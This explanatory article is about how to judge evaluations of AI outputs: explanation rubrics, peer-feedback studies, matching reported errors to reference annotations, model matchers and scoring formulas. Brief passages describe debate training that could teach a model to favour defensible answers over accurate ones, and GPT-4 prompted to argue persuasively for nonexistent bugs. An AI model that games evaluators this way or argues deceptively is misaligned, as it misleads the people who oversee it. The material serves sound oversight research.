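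Raters then decide whether the explanation is a good or bad example of its type. A commentary has to pass six checks: grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. A justification's evidence also has to be plausible, and an argument has to make the writer's stance clear.

To test the rubric, the researchers built a dataset called CUBE from multiple-choice questions on four tasks: choosing the most likely next sentence, identifying logical fallacies, reading comprehension and grading essays by learners of English. Six language models, all now outdated, each answered 4,000 questions and explained their choices, producing 24,000 explanations. Seven people wrote another 2,420 explanations for 440 of the questions. Four were contractors who worked on all the tasks, and the other three were language-assessment professionals who worked only on reading comprehension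 and essay grading.

Only 5,060 of these 26,420 explanations have ratings. Two human experts and GPT-4o rated 920, and GPT-4o alone rated the other 4,140. The two experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on its parts and qualities. These figures use a custom measure that penalises disagreements according to their level in the rubric, so they aren't comparable with kappa.

On three of the tasks, people and models tended to write commentaries when their answers were wrong and justifications when they were right. On the fallacy questions, people still tended to write commentaries when they were wrong, but models tended to write arguments. The researchers suspect this is because a passage can contain more than one fallacy.

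A hard question can cause both a wrong answer and a lack of evidence, so the result doesn't show that evidence makes people more accurate. The order of the checks may also contribute to the result. If an explanation fails any of the six checks for commentaries, the rater labels it a bad commentary and stops, even if it contains evidence. Most of the models' bad commentaries failed on conciseness, so some of them may have been wordy justifications. An evaluation without evidence is worth rechecking, but it may still be right.

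The emphasis on style can also favour the less informative explanation. In one pair of examples, the commentaries explain why a passage that tries to get someone called Luke to eat his dinner commits a fallacy. The commentary labelled good calls the reason given to Luke subjective and invalid. The one labelled bad repeats what was on the menu, but it also explains that the passage appeals to Luke's emotions by making him feel guilty about starving children. A developer would learn more about what is wrong with the passage from the second commentary.

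Rubrik also doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that a poor explanation may come from poor communication rather than poor reasoning. Unsound reasoning can also be well presented. "It sorts in the wrong order, because the exercise asks for the greatest height first" has an action, a reason and something that looks like evidence, so it could pass every check if the rater doesn't read the program. For evaluations of AI outputs, it is better to check whether the explanation is true, then whether it is complete, and to consider style only if it makes the explanation hard to understand.

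### What helps the reader

An explanation can be true and complete without helping the person who has to fix the output. Education researchers have studied this with peer feedback, in which students comment on each other's drafts and then revise their own. Nelson and Schunn analysed 1,073 comments on 24 essays from an American history course at the University of Pittsburgh. They recorded whether each criticism located the problem, explained it and offered a solution, and whether the writer then made the change. Patchan and colleagues (2016) studied over 7,500 comments to 189 writers and also measured whether the revisions improved the essays. In *From feedback to revisions*, Wu and Schunn followed 185 American high-school students and focused on comments about matters such as thesis, evidence and organisation.

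| Study | Location | Explanation | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nelson and Schunn | Writers understood the problem more often (83% against 59%) | Writers understood the problem less often (62% against 79%) | Writers made the change more often (58% against 48%) |
| Patchan | Writers made the change more often, but it was less likely to improve the essay | Not studied | Writers made the change less often |
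| Wu and Schunn | Not studied | The odds that writers made the change were about twice as high | Writers understood the comment more often |

The early result on explanations is surprising. Nelson and Schunn suggest that beginners may explain problems badly and confuse the writer. Another possibility is that reviewers explain only problems that are already hard to understand. The measurement was also weak. The study inferred understanding from writers' remarks about the feedback, which were available for only about 150 criticisms, and it counted a criticism as understood unless the writer said otherwise. Coders agreed less on whether a comment explained the problem (kappa = 0.55) than on whether it gave a location (0.69).

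Wu and Schunn had about ten times as many comments with such remarks, and their coders agreed better on explanations (kappa = 0.71). They also accounted for the comment's length and the quality of the first draft. Their finding that explanations help therefore deserves more weight. The benefit may depend on guidance, though, because their students had a detailed rubric, which Wu and Schunn expected to make the explanations clearer.

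The evidence on solutions is less consistent. Offering solutions was associated with more changes in the 2009 study and fewer in Patchan's, while Wu and Schunn found only that specific solutions made comments easier to understand. None of the three studies assigned the types of comment at random, so reviewers may have offered solutions for different kinds of problems. Yang and Schunn (2026) note that the benefits of peer feedback in general still vary greatly between studies, courses, assignments and types of feedback.

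Patchan's results also show that a writer can act on a comment without improving the essay. Comments on the essay's substance were more likely to lead to improvements than comments tied to a specific place. One plausible reason is that small faults are the easiest to locate. A developer who judged evaluators by how many of their suggestions are carried out could end up rewarding those who report trivial errors.

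These studies are only indirect evidence about AI outputs, because students can ignore a comment out of pride or lack of time, and the reviewers were beginners. But understanding a problem matters to anyone who has to fix it. In Nelson and Schunn's data, writers made 69 percent of the changes when they understood the problem and 46 percent when they didn't. Saying where a problem is and how to fix it may both help readers understand it, so evaluators shouldn't treat an explanation as a replacement for either.

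Wu and Schunn also found that writers were less likely to follow suggestions that contained words such as "maybe" or "I think". An evaluator of AI outputs who is unsure should still say so, because false confidence would mislead whoever uses the evaluation. The evaluator can record their confidence in a separate field and keep the explanation direct.

### Error categories

Many evaluation forms have a field for the error's category, such as "calculation error" or "missing case". Categories make errors easy to count, and evaluators can use a list of them as a reminder of what to look for. Someone who sees "repeated values" on a list of common programming errors is more likely to test the code with 900, 900 and 800.

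A category can't replace the explanation, because very different errors can fall into the same category. "Missing case" would fit the error in the hills program, but it would also fit a program that fails when every height is zero. An evaluator who picked "missing case" from a menu might have either error in mind, or neither.

Recent work on models uses categories in a more promising way. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) built lists of errors from models' failures in programming, mathematics and chemical engineering. They took reasoning that had led to wrong answers and had a language model cut it to the steps that affected the answer, compare those steps with the correct solution where one was available, and describe what had gone wrong. This produced about 250 errors for each field.

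Each entry has a keyword and explains an error through a description of fewer than 25 words and details of how to recognise the error in new reasoning. A model judge first picks the keywords that fit the reasoning and then checks only the entries under those keywords. If any entry applies, the judge marks the reasoning as incorrect. The keywords are deliberately broad, so they serve only to narrow the search.

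The lists improved the judge's accuracy by up to 11.6 percent, mainly because the judge caught more of the incorrect reasoning. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model might gain less. The test measured only verdicts, so if the judge ticked an entry unrelated to the real error, it still got credit as long as the final answer was wrong. To find out whether the lists improve explanations, someone would have to compare the ticked entries with expert accounts of the errors.

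Human evaluators could also use such a list as a set of things to check. They should write the explanation before choosing a category, because seeing the categories first can lead them to fit the error to the nearest one. The list also needs an "other" option, because a list built from past failures can't include every new one.

### Explaining a verdict of "correct"

An evaluator who finds no error has no claim to attack, but "I found nothing wrong" is a weak justification, because someone who barely read the output could write the same. A better one says which errors the evaluator looked for and how they would have shown up. If an evaluator has to supply four passing tests, as in Python650, these would be a good choice for a repaired version of the hills program:

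| The three greatest heights | Error that the test would expose |
| --- | --- |
| 900, 900 and 800 | The program skips repeated heights |
| 10,000, 900 and 80 | The program compares the heights as text, which puts 900 before 10,000 |
| 800, 700 and 600, with 800 entered last | The program ignores the last number |
| 0, 0 and 0 | The program treats zero as a missing value |

Evaluators can also check a solution by solving the problem another way. Suppose a model uses a formula to get 48 kilometres per hour for the car's average speed. The evaluator can choose a distance, say 120 kilometres each way. The car then takes two hours to get there and three to return, so it covers 240 kilometres in five hours, which confirms the answer. This doesn't confirm every step of the model's reasoning, so the evaluator still has to read that reasoning. For a factual text, the equivalent is to give a source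 for each claim the conclusion depends on.

The form should separate "I checked this and it is right" from "I noticed no problem". When experts reviewed the 191 correct solutions for GPQA Diamond Plus, they were confident in 143 and revised or rewrote 45. For the remaining three, they would say only that the new version added no errors to the original. That is useful to know, but recording those three as "correct" would overstate what the experts established.

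Readers who already agree with a conclusion have less reason to examine the reasoning behind it, which may be why only one of the two annotators noticed most of the flaws in Python650's arguments for the right verdict. A reviewer of a "correct" verdict should therefore look at the checks behind it, for instance by rerunning a test or opening a source.

### Errors that experts can't explain

Most English speakers notice at once that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule about the order of adjectives. Experts often have the same experience in their fields. A doctor may sense that a treatment plan is wrong before working out why. If evaluators get credit only for errors they can explain, they may leave out the ones they can't, or make up a reason for a judgement they have already made.

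Recchia and colleagues describe a version of this problem in AI debate. Suppose a model has to argue for the most likely next word in a document. It may identify the right word from many statistical patterns that it can't describe, while a different word is easier to defend. Training the model to win debates could then teach it to choose the defensible word over the accurate one. They expect the same problem wherever pattern recognition works better than explicit reasoning. A rubric that rewards explanations could also lead human evaluators to favour defensible judgements over accurate ones.

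Plausible reasons are also easy to produce. When simpler prompts failed to produce an argument against one of the Python650 programs, the researchers got one by asking GPT-4 to imagine a manipulative programmer who would argue persuasively that a program had a bug even if it had none.

The part of the objection about invented reasons is easier to answer, because an explanation of an error doesn't have to describe how the evaluator found it. Mathematicians often guess that a statement is true before they find a proof, and the proof is just as valid. The hills program fails on 900, 900 and 800 whether the evaluator read the code carefully or just had a bad feeling about the loop. A reason that the evaluator thought of afterwards does harm only if it is false and nobody checks it.

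Errors that experts can't put into words are a more serious difficulty. One remedy, short of dropping the explanation altogether, is to let the form accept "flawed, but I can't say why" as a verdict and have a second expert look for the cause. Developers can also test how reliable such verdicts are by giving the evaluator outputs with errors the developers already know about. An expert's unexplained objections are worth having if they are right nine times out of ten, but the expert's confidence shouldn't count for much if they are right no more often than chance.

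Intuition may also be less reliable for AI outputs, because experts develop it mostly by seeing people's mistakes, and a model's mistakes may look different. The experts who revised the flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus deliberately made many of the errors subtle enough to fool people with some training in the subject. An evaluator who relied on whether a solution felt right would struggle to find them.

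The objection is strongest where reasons are hard to check, as with the style of an essay or the tone of a reply to a grieving customer. Requiring a rule for every complaint there would favour faults that happen to have one, such as a split infinitive, over faults that matter more. Evaluators should be free to give a comparison instead here. If an evaluator writes "a big red ball" next to "a red big ball", any fluent speaker can see the error, even if neither of them can state the rule.

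## Deciding whether two evaluations report the same error

Once an evaluator has located and explained an error, someone has to decide whether it is the same error the experts recorded in the reference annotation. A program can compare the step numbers, but people who find the same error rarely explain it in the same words, so a person or a model has to read and compare the explanations. A careless reader can mark a correct evaluation as wrong.

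### The matching procedure in *FindTheFlaws*

Recchia and colleagues gave this job to a model. It receives the question, the proposed solution, the reference annotation and the evaluation, and then follows these steps:

1. Check whether the reference annotation identifies any errors in the solution.
2. Quote the passages that describe errors, and list the errors.
3. Quote and list the errors in the evaluation in the same way.
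4. Compare the two lists, looking at where each error is and what is wrong there.
5. Return "equivalent" if both texts explicitly mention the same errors, and "different" if they don't.

The model is not allowed to reinterpret an error, assume the evaluator meant something unstated, or give an intermediate grade. For the CELS arguments, it compares the two texts sentence by sentence. If one text labels a sentence correct and the other labels it flawed, the model returns "different" without comparing the reasons.

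The hills program provides a real example. Two annotators quoted the same sentence and objected to GPT-4's claim that the comparison with the previous height was harmless. One wrote that a repeated height goes missing, making the output ambiguous. The other wrote only that the program may not print all three heights if some are duplicates.

Suppose the longer comment is the reference. The comments match in place, because both annotators quoted the same sentence, and in content, because both say that the check does affect correctness and that a repeated height goes missing. The right result is therefore "equivalent". But a matcher could count the ambiguous output as a second error, fail to find it in the shorter comment and return "different". The rule doesn't settle whether the ambiguous output is a second error or another consequence of the first.

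Requiring errors to be explicit matters more in mathematics. One problem in Modified TheoremQA asks whether the rational numbers form a group under the operation a ∘ b = a + b + 3. In a group, (a ∘ b) ∘ c must always equal a ∘ (b ∘ c), and here both come to a + b + c + 6. In step 2, the flawed solution writes a + (b ∘ c) instead of a ∘ (b ∘ c), gets a + b + c + 3, and concludes in step 5 that this isn't a group. Suppose the reference says, "Step 2 replaces the outer operation with ordinary addition, which leaves out a 3." Here are four evaluations, made up for illustration:

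| Evaluation | Same place | Same error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "In step 2, the right-hand side is 3 too small, because a + (b ∘ c) should be a ∘ (b ∘ c)." | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| "The solution forgets to add 3 when it applies the operation the second time." | Not stated | Yes | Depends on the matcher |
| "Step 2 is wrong, because the operation is associative." | Yes | Not stated | Different |
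| "Step 5 is wrong, because this is a group." | No | No | Different |

The evaluator in the third row may have done the calculation and seen no need to write it down, or may have guessed that an exercise like this one would turn out to be a group. A strict matcher denies credit in both cases. This is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether evaluators understand the error, because vague statements fit many different errors. But evaluators need to know the rule before they start, or the score will partly measure how much they chose to write.

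The model has to check that the evaluation mentions the reference's errors, but the prompt has no instructions for evaluations that mention other errors as well. An evaluation that lists ten suspected errors, nine of them imaginary, could therefore still be judged "equivalent" to the reference.

### How experts fare under the strict rule

Recchia and colleagues applied the same procedure to experts' evaluations. The table shows how many flawed items the experts rejected and how many of their descriptions matched the reference. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, assuming that nobody who accepted a flawed item got credit for naming its error.

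| Material | Flawed items rejected | Error matched | Matched, as a share of those rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial MedQA answers | 44.4% | 34.4% | 77% |
| Arguments about programs | 91.6% | 59.6% | 65% |
| Law sentences | 81.6% | 58.7% | 72% |
| Surgery sentences | 89.7% | 84.6% | 94% |
| Lojban sentences | 86.7% | 86.7% | 100% |

The strictness of the matching rule explains little of why the clinicians scored only 34.4 percent on Adversarial MedQA. They accepted 55.6 percent of the flawed answers, so in those cases they had no error to describe. They rejected only about 10 percent with a description that didn't match. Some of the acceptances may reflect real medical disagreement, since the researchers kept any question on which at least one of the two original clinicians agreed with the answer key.

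The pattern is reversed for the arguments about programs, in which GPT-4 argues for a wrong conclusion, such as that a faulty program works. The programmers rejected nearly all of these arguments but often gave a different reason from the reference. They had agreed on whether almost every program was correct, so few of the mismatches can come from misunderstanding the program. A bad argument can also contain several errors, such as a misreading of a line of code, a false inference from it and a false conclusion, and two competent programmers may each object to a different one. Recchia and colleagues likewise suspect that the figure is low because consistent descriptions are hard to get. Using one annotator's comments as the only reference made this worse, because a valid objection earned no credit if the reference didn't include it.

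Sentence-level evaluations are easier to compare because both are about the same sentence and only their reasons can differ. The figures for surgery and Lojban are accordingly high, though the surgery figure is based on only 39 flawed sentences. Law is the exception, perhaps because a legal claim can be wrong for more than one reason.

The lowest expert figure, 26.4 percent, is for arguments that reach the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, and it is low largely because of how the researchers had to calculate it. For most of these arguments, only one of the two annotators had noticed a flaw. The researchers used that annotator's comment as the reference, so the other annotator, who had found nothing, couldn't match it. If this happened in more than half of the cases, the figure could not have reached 50 percent, and when both annotators did report a flaw, their reports matched more than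 half of the time. The figure therefore mostly measures how often a second programmer notices a flaw or agrees that it is one. In the published example, only one annotator objects to GPT-4's vague argument against the hills program.

The researchers had no second group of experts for Modified TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond Plus, so they instead used a model that was given both solutions with their labels. Because the labels show which solution is flawed, a mismatch is more likely to mean that the model and the experts identified different steps as the first error.

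The 2025 version of the paper reports match rates of 73.8 percent on GPQA Diamond Plus and 92.6 percent on Modified TheoremQA, but it attributes them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text and to o3-mini in a figure caption. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 attributes rates of 78.5 and 90.5 percent to o3. The confidence intervals overlap, so the change of model made no clear difference. Both versions say Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the matching, but the model version number they give belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone reproducing the results should check the published code.

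The stand-in's results show that about a fifth of the first errors in GPQA Diamond Plus are open to dispute, or at least hard to describe in a way that satisfies the rule, even for a reader who has the correct solution. Human experts might do better or worse than the stand-in.

### Real errors that the reference lacks

An evaluation can also fail to match because the reference is incomplete. In one version of the baker's problem, the model makes a second, independent mistake by writing that 11 × $3 = $36. If the reference lists only the false subtraction in step 2, an evaluator who reports both errors has one report that matches and one that doesn't. Counting the second report as a false alarm would penalise her for finding a real error that is missing from the reference.

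Another expert can adjudicate an unmatched report by examining the output and deciding whether the reported error is real. Adjudicating every unmatched report can be expensive, but some are quick to check. If the evaluator supplied a failing input or quoted a contradicting source, the adjudicator only has to run the program or open the source. An unmatched error that several evaluators reported independently is also worth adjudicating, as is any report that would change a decision, such as whether to keep paying an evaluator.

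For the rest, an adjudicator can check a random sample to estimate how much the reference is missing. Suppose the adjudicator checks 40 of 200 unmatched reports and finds that 10 are real. The best estimate is that a quarter of the 200 are real, although with so small a sample the share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 percent. Even 12 percent would make the evaluators' false-alarm counts misleading.

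The adjudicator should know the subject and should have written neither the reference nor the evaluation. It also helps to hide which text is the reference, because people may give the "official" annotation the benefit of the doubt. *FindTheFlaws* used an outside lecturer for disputed programs, but had no such person for medicine and excluded the disputed questions. Excluding questions is cheaper than adjudicating them, but it removed 97 of the 319 questions.

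*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough procedure. Hired annotators and a separate internal group each decided whether 2,458 AI outputs met a given requirement. The two groups agreed 90.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.808), and the researchers rechecked the evidence wherever the groups differed. The work took about 500 hours. Before it began, the researchers removed about 6 percent of the requirements because nobody could have checked them, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. A reference annotation can have the same fault if it says that an explanation is "not clear enough" without saying for whom.

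When the adjudicator confirms a new error, the researchers should add it to the reference and match everyone's evaluations again. Otherwise only the person whose report led to the adjudication gets credit for finding it. In a dataset that records only first errors, a newly found error in an earlier step replaces the old reference.

Adjudicators should check the unmatched reports and a sample of the matches. If the reference lists an error that doesn't exist, an evaluator who makes the same mistake gets a match, so checking only the unmatched reports won't reveal it.

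### When the answer key is wrong

Even an answer key that contains only final answers can be unreliable. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of these flags were valid, but had people review them before it released new scores.

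A month later, Epoch AI published a corrected set. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Errors therefore affected 42 percent of the problems, and were about as common in the main set (128 of 300) as in the hardest tier (19 of 50). The total is higher than the review's early estimate, perhaps because it also includes errors that were not fatal. Some of the errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers, but either kind can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

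The answers in GPQA Diamond, the source of GPQA Diamond Plus, are in less doubt. Recchia and colleagues cite an estimate that between 74 and 100 percent of them are correct. They consider the lower figure too pessimistic because OpenAI had reported that o3 answered 87.7 percent of the questions correctly, which would be difficult if more than 12.3 percent of them were faulty. This reasoning holds only if the model rarely makes the same mistake as the answer key. The researchers also excluded seven questions after their own experts disagreed with the question writers.

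Selecting questions that a model gets wrong makes errors in the answer key more common. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 80 percent of the other 970 correctly. It will disagree with the key on 194 of those and on most of the 30 faulty questions, say 27. If a researcher then builds a difficult dataset from the 221 questions the model was marked wrong on, 12 percent will have a wrong key, compared with 3 percent of the original exam. Adversarial MedQA selected most of its questions this way. This doesn't show how many of the 97 disputed questions have a wrong key, but it is a good reason not to assume that the clinicians were mistaken.

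Evaluators should therefore have a way to dispute the key, and a dispute backed by a checkable reason should be adjudicated before the evaluator loses credit. Disagreement from someone who is usually right is especially informative. Epoch AI's review suggests that models can help find suspicious entries, as long as people make the final decision.

### Models as matchers

A model can match thousands of evaluations in the time an expert needs for a few, but it can wrongly return "equivalent" for two different errors. This false positive rewards someone who missed the real error. The model can also return "different" for two descriptions of the same error, a false negative that denies credit to someone who found it. Recchia and colleagues warn that their matching model may also favour certain styles of explanation.

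The closest large test of this ability is by Peng and colleagues, who used their human labels to assess 18 models. Each model had to decide whether an output met one requirement, which is similar to deciding whether an evaluation mentions one particular error. But the outputs were much longer than most evaluations. Research reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and records of coding agents at work averaged 49,400.

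They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of met requirements recognised + share of unmet requirements recognised) / 2

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. On research reports, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7 percent, and the human annotators scored 94.5 percent against the final labels. On coding, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4 percent, and the annotators scored 90.5 percent. The best models therefore did about as well as the annotators, and newer models may do better.

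Balanced accuracy hides which kind of mistake a matcher makes. If *n* is the share of evaluations that really name the reference error, *s* is the share of true matches the matcher recognises and *f* is the share of non-matches it wrongly accepts, then

measured share = n × s + (1 − n) × f

All three matchers in this made-up example have a balanced accuracy of 90 percent:

| Matcher | *s* | *f* | Result for an evaluator who names 20% of the errors | Result for an evaluator who names 80% |
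| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 90% | 10% | 26% | 74% |
| Strict | 80% | 0% | 16% | 64% |
| Lenient | 100% | 20% | 36% | 84% |

With the lenient matcher, the weak evaluator seems almost twice as good as she is. All three matchers also shrink the difference between the evaluators from 60 points to 48. Researchers can undo the distortion if they know *s* and *f*:

n = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

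To estimate the two rates, people have to decide by hand whether the two evaluations in each of a sample of pairs report the same error, then compare their decisions with the model's. The rates can differ between subjects, so medicine and programming need separate samples.

Peng and colleagues read through the models' mistakes and found two common causes. Sometimes models accepted partial evidence as sufficient, which produces false positives. Other times they added demands that the requirement didn't contain, such as particular wording, which produces false negatives. In one example, an assistant was required not to reveal its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused but mentioned the hidden rule behind its refusal. The judging model approved this because the key had stayed secret. A matcher makes the same kind of mistake if it credits an evaluation for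 saying something true about the right step without identifying the error the reference describes.

A model can be strict on one task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 tended to add demands when judging coding but to accept partial reasoning in research reports. The strongest models also made mostly different mistakes. For three of them, the average overlap was only 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, and pairs on which the two disagree are good candidates for human review.

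Telling a model to be strict does not reliably control this. On coding, a strict prompt raised the score of the weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points but lowered the score of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Asking about four or five requirements at once lowered every tested model's coding score, often by ten points or more. Having a model vote several times helped, mostly within the first three to five votes, but repeated votes can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

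Elaborate instructions don't necessarily help either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of having models grade open-ended answers, including essays and biology questions, by comparing the models' scores with experts' scores. A single plain rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to the baseline graders. Splitting the criteria into smaller parts did consistently worse than simpler methods. In several cases, models using the plain rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders, but that comparison comes from a small pilot.

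This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that models should judge one requirement at a time, because the tasks differ. Dev and colleagues' models had to produce an overall score, and small mistakes on separate criteria can add up when a program combines them. Neither study tested error matching. A sensible start would be to give the matcher one reported error and one reference error, ask whether they describe the same mistake in the same place, and check its answers against human decisions before adding anything more complicated.

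### Checking reported errors without a reference

One can also check whether a reported error exists without comparing it with a reference. Shao and colleagues do this for proofs with meta-verification, in which a second checker judges whether the problems a verifier reports are real and justify the score it gave.

Two evaluations of the flawed solution about groups, again made up, both give it a 0. The first reads, "Step 3 is wrong, because −3 is not the identity element. Score: 0." A score of 0 may well be right, since the solution reaches a false conclusion. But the reported problem doesn't exist, because a ∘ (−3) = a + (−3) + 3 = a, as it should for an identity element. The second reads, "Step 1 doesn't explain why the sum of rational numbers is rational. Score: 0." That explanation is missing, but the omission is too trivial to justify a 0.

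Shao and colleagues conclude that meta-verification largely reduces invented problems. The analyses' average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but we can't tell from that how many invented problems remained. An average of 0.96 could mean that 4 percent of the analyses were worthless or that 8 percent were half right.

This kind of check can catch false alarms but not omissions. An evaluator who reports one trivial fault, overlooks a fatal one and gives a high score would pass, because the trivial fault exists and is consistent with the score. Shao and colleagues partly address this by also rewarding the verifier for matching the experts' scores, since a verifier that misses a fatal error will usually get the score wrong. This still requires a reference, but experts can provide a score more quickly than a complete list of errors. For proofs that are hard to verify, the researchers replaced the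 experts' scores with labels from additional rounds of automatic verification. More rounds give the verifier more chances to find an error, but an error it misses every time will still go unnoticed.

An evaluation's score can be almost unrelated to the problems it lists, so it is useful to ask whether the problems justify the score. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) had three open models from 2024 evaluate summaries and stories. Each model listed the errors it found, rated their severity and then gave an overall score. The researchers edited the list and had the model produce the score again. When they deleted all but one of the errors, only 32 to 37 percent of the scores changed. When they added a critical error that supposedly ruined the whole text, more than half of the scores for stories stayed the same. Rewriting the explanations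 to sound more or less serious generally affected the scores more than changing the severity ratings did.

Newer models' scores may match their reasons more closely, but people can also settle on a score first and look for reasons afterwards. A reviewer can test for this by asking an evaluator what score they would give if the worst error they listed did not exist.

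## Turning an evaluation into a score

Projects often need a number for each evaluation, for instance to decide which evaluators to keep or how much to reward a model that writes critiques. Even when everyone agrees on which reported errors are real, someone has to decide how much weight to give each part of the evaluation, and that choice can change which evaluator scores highest.

### A five-level scale

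The scale below is an illustration, not an established standard. An evaluation of a flawed output gets the highest level whose conditions it fully meets.

| Level | What the evaluation achieves | Example for the hills program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Wrong verdict | "Correct. It prints the right heights for the first sample." |
| 1 | Right verdict, but no real error named | "Wrong. It sorts the heights in the wrong order." |
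| 2 | Real error located | "Wrong. The fault is in the line that compares each height with the one before." |
| 3 | Error located and explained | "Wrong. The line that compares each height with the one before skips a repeated height. For 900, 900 and 800 it prints two lines, and the exercise requires three." |
| 4 | Error located, explained and correctly repaired | The level 3 evaluation, plus "Delete the comparison and the `continue` under it." |

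Some evaluations fit the scale badly. "Wrong. Delete the comparison and the `continue` under it" gets only level 2 because it doesn't explain the error, even though the repair works. "Wrong. For 900, 900 and 800 it prints only two lines" falls between levels 1 and 2, since it proves that the program fails but doesn't locate the error. A project team could reasonably give it level 2, because a programmer can use the input to find the faulty line, but the team should settle such cases before scoring starts.

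GPT-4's argument that the comparison is unnecessary and the program is correct gets level 0, the same as an evaluation by someone who never read the code. But a developer could have learned where to look from GPT-4's argument, so each part of an evaluation is worth recording along with its level.

A correct output has no error to locate, so levels 2 to 4 don't apply to it. If accepting a correct output earned level 4, someone who accepted everything would average 2 on a set where half the outputs are correct, without finding any errors. A separate scale for correct outputs is better: 0 for rejecting the output, 1 for accepting it without saying how they checked it, and 2 for accepting it and describing checks that would have exposed likely errors.

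Averages of the levels can also mislead. An evaluator who reaches level 4 on half of the flawed outputs and level 0 on the rest averages 2, and so does one who reaches level 2 every time. But the first has repaired half of the outputs and the second has repaired none. Reporting the share of evaluations at each level shows this difference.

### Weighted sums and gates

Another approach is to score each part separately and add up the results. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that check 2,999 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The model being tested judges each solution, names the first wrong step if there is one, and explains the error. Its MR-Score is a weighted sum:

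MR-Score = 0.2 × verdict + 0.3 × step + 0.5 × reason

Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as clearly as possible while allowing for the difficulty of each task. The values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the scores in their results. "Step" is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the right first error, and "reason" is the share for which it also explains that error correctly. "Verdict" is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

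MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (a + c) × (b + d) × (c + d))

Here *a* is the number of correct solutions the model accepts, *b* the flawed ones it accepts, *c* the correct ones it rejects and *d* the flawed ones it rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1, guessing scores about 0, and always giving the same answer scores 0. Negative values count as 0. The researchers chose this measure because many of the models accepted or rejected nearly everything.

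GPT-4 Turbo, the best model at the time, scored 0.633 for verdicts, 0.488 for steps and 0.463 for reasons, so its MR-Score was 0.2 × 0.633 + 0.3 × 0.488 + 0.5 × 0.463 = 0.505. A model with perfect verdicts that never located an error would still have scored 0.2.

In a gated score, a later part counts only if the earlier ones are right. The MR-Score already has one such gate, since a reason counts only if the verdict and the step are right. A stricter version gives one point when verdict, step and reason are all right, and otherwise nothing. The choice matters for these two made-up evaluators, who each check 100 correct and 100 flawed solutions:

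| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solutions accepted | 95 | 80 |
| Flawed solutions rejected | 95 | 60 |
| First wrong step named | 50 | 42 |
| Step and reason both right | 30 | 40 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| MR-Score | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Strictly gated score | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Evaluator A solves each problem herself and compares her final answer with the AI's. Her verdicts are very accurate, but she often can't say what went wrong. Evaluator B reads the steps and misses more errors, but she understands nearly all of the ones she finds. A scores higher under the weighted sum, and B scores higher under the gated score.

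The gated score doesn't count the 20 correct solutions that B rejected. Combining it with the share of correct solutions accepted, using the F1 formula from *ProcessBench*, gives 0.46 for A and 0.53 for B, so B still scores higher. A is still the better choice for a project that only needs to filter out bad solutions, while B is more useful for repairing the solutions or training a critic on the evaluations.

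Strict gates also make a score more sensitive to mistakes in matching. If a matcher wrongly rejects a tenth of B's correct explanations, her gated score falls by 10 percent, but her MR-Score falls by only 5 percent.

A lenient matcher causes the opposite problem. Zeng and colleagues had people and GPT-4 Turbo check the same explanations. People accepted 677 of GPT-4's explanations and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 732, an increase of 8 percent. For a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, people accepted 99 and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 139, an increase of 40 percent. The weaker model gained proportionally more, and explanations carry the most weight in the score.

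### Several errors and false alarms

When an output has several errors, precision and recall can count whole errors instead of marked words. Precision is then the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the evaluator reports.

Suppose a research summary contains five errors. One evaluator reports four errors, three of which are real, and another reports 20, including all five.

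| | Errors reported | Real errors among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short list | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Long list | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If the project rewarded evaluators only for the errors they found, the long list would win five to three. Evaluators could add guesses without penalty, and someone else would have to check them.

OpenAI faced this problem with CriticGPT, a model from 2024 that writes comments on faulty code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compare two imaginary critiques of the same program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes only two minor complaints. To keep these qualities apart, the researchers had contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on four questions:

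- Does it cover all the clear and severe problems?
- Does it catch a particular bug chosen in advance?
- Does it contain invented bugs or nitpicks?
- How helpful is it overall, including its style?

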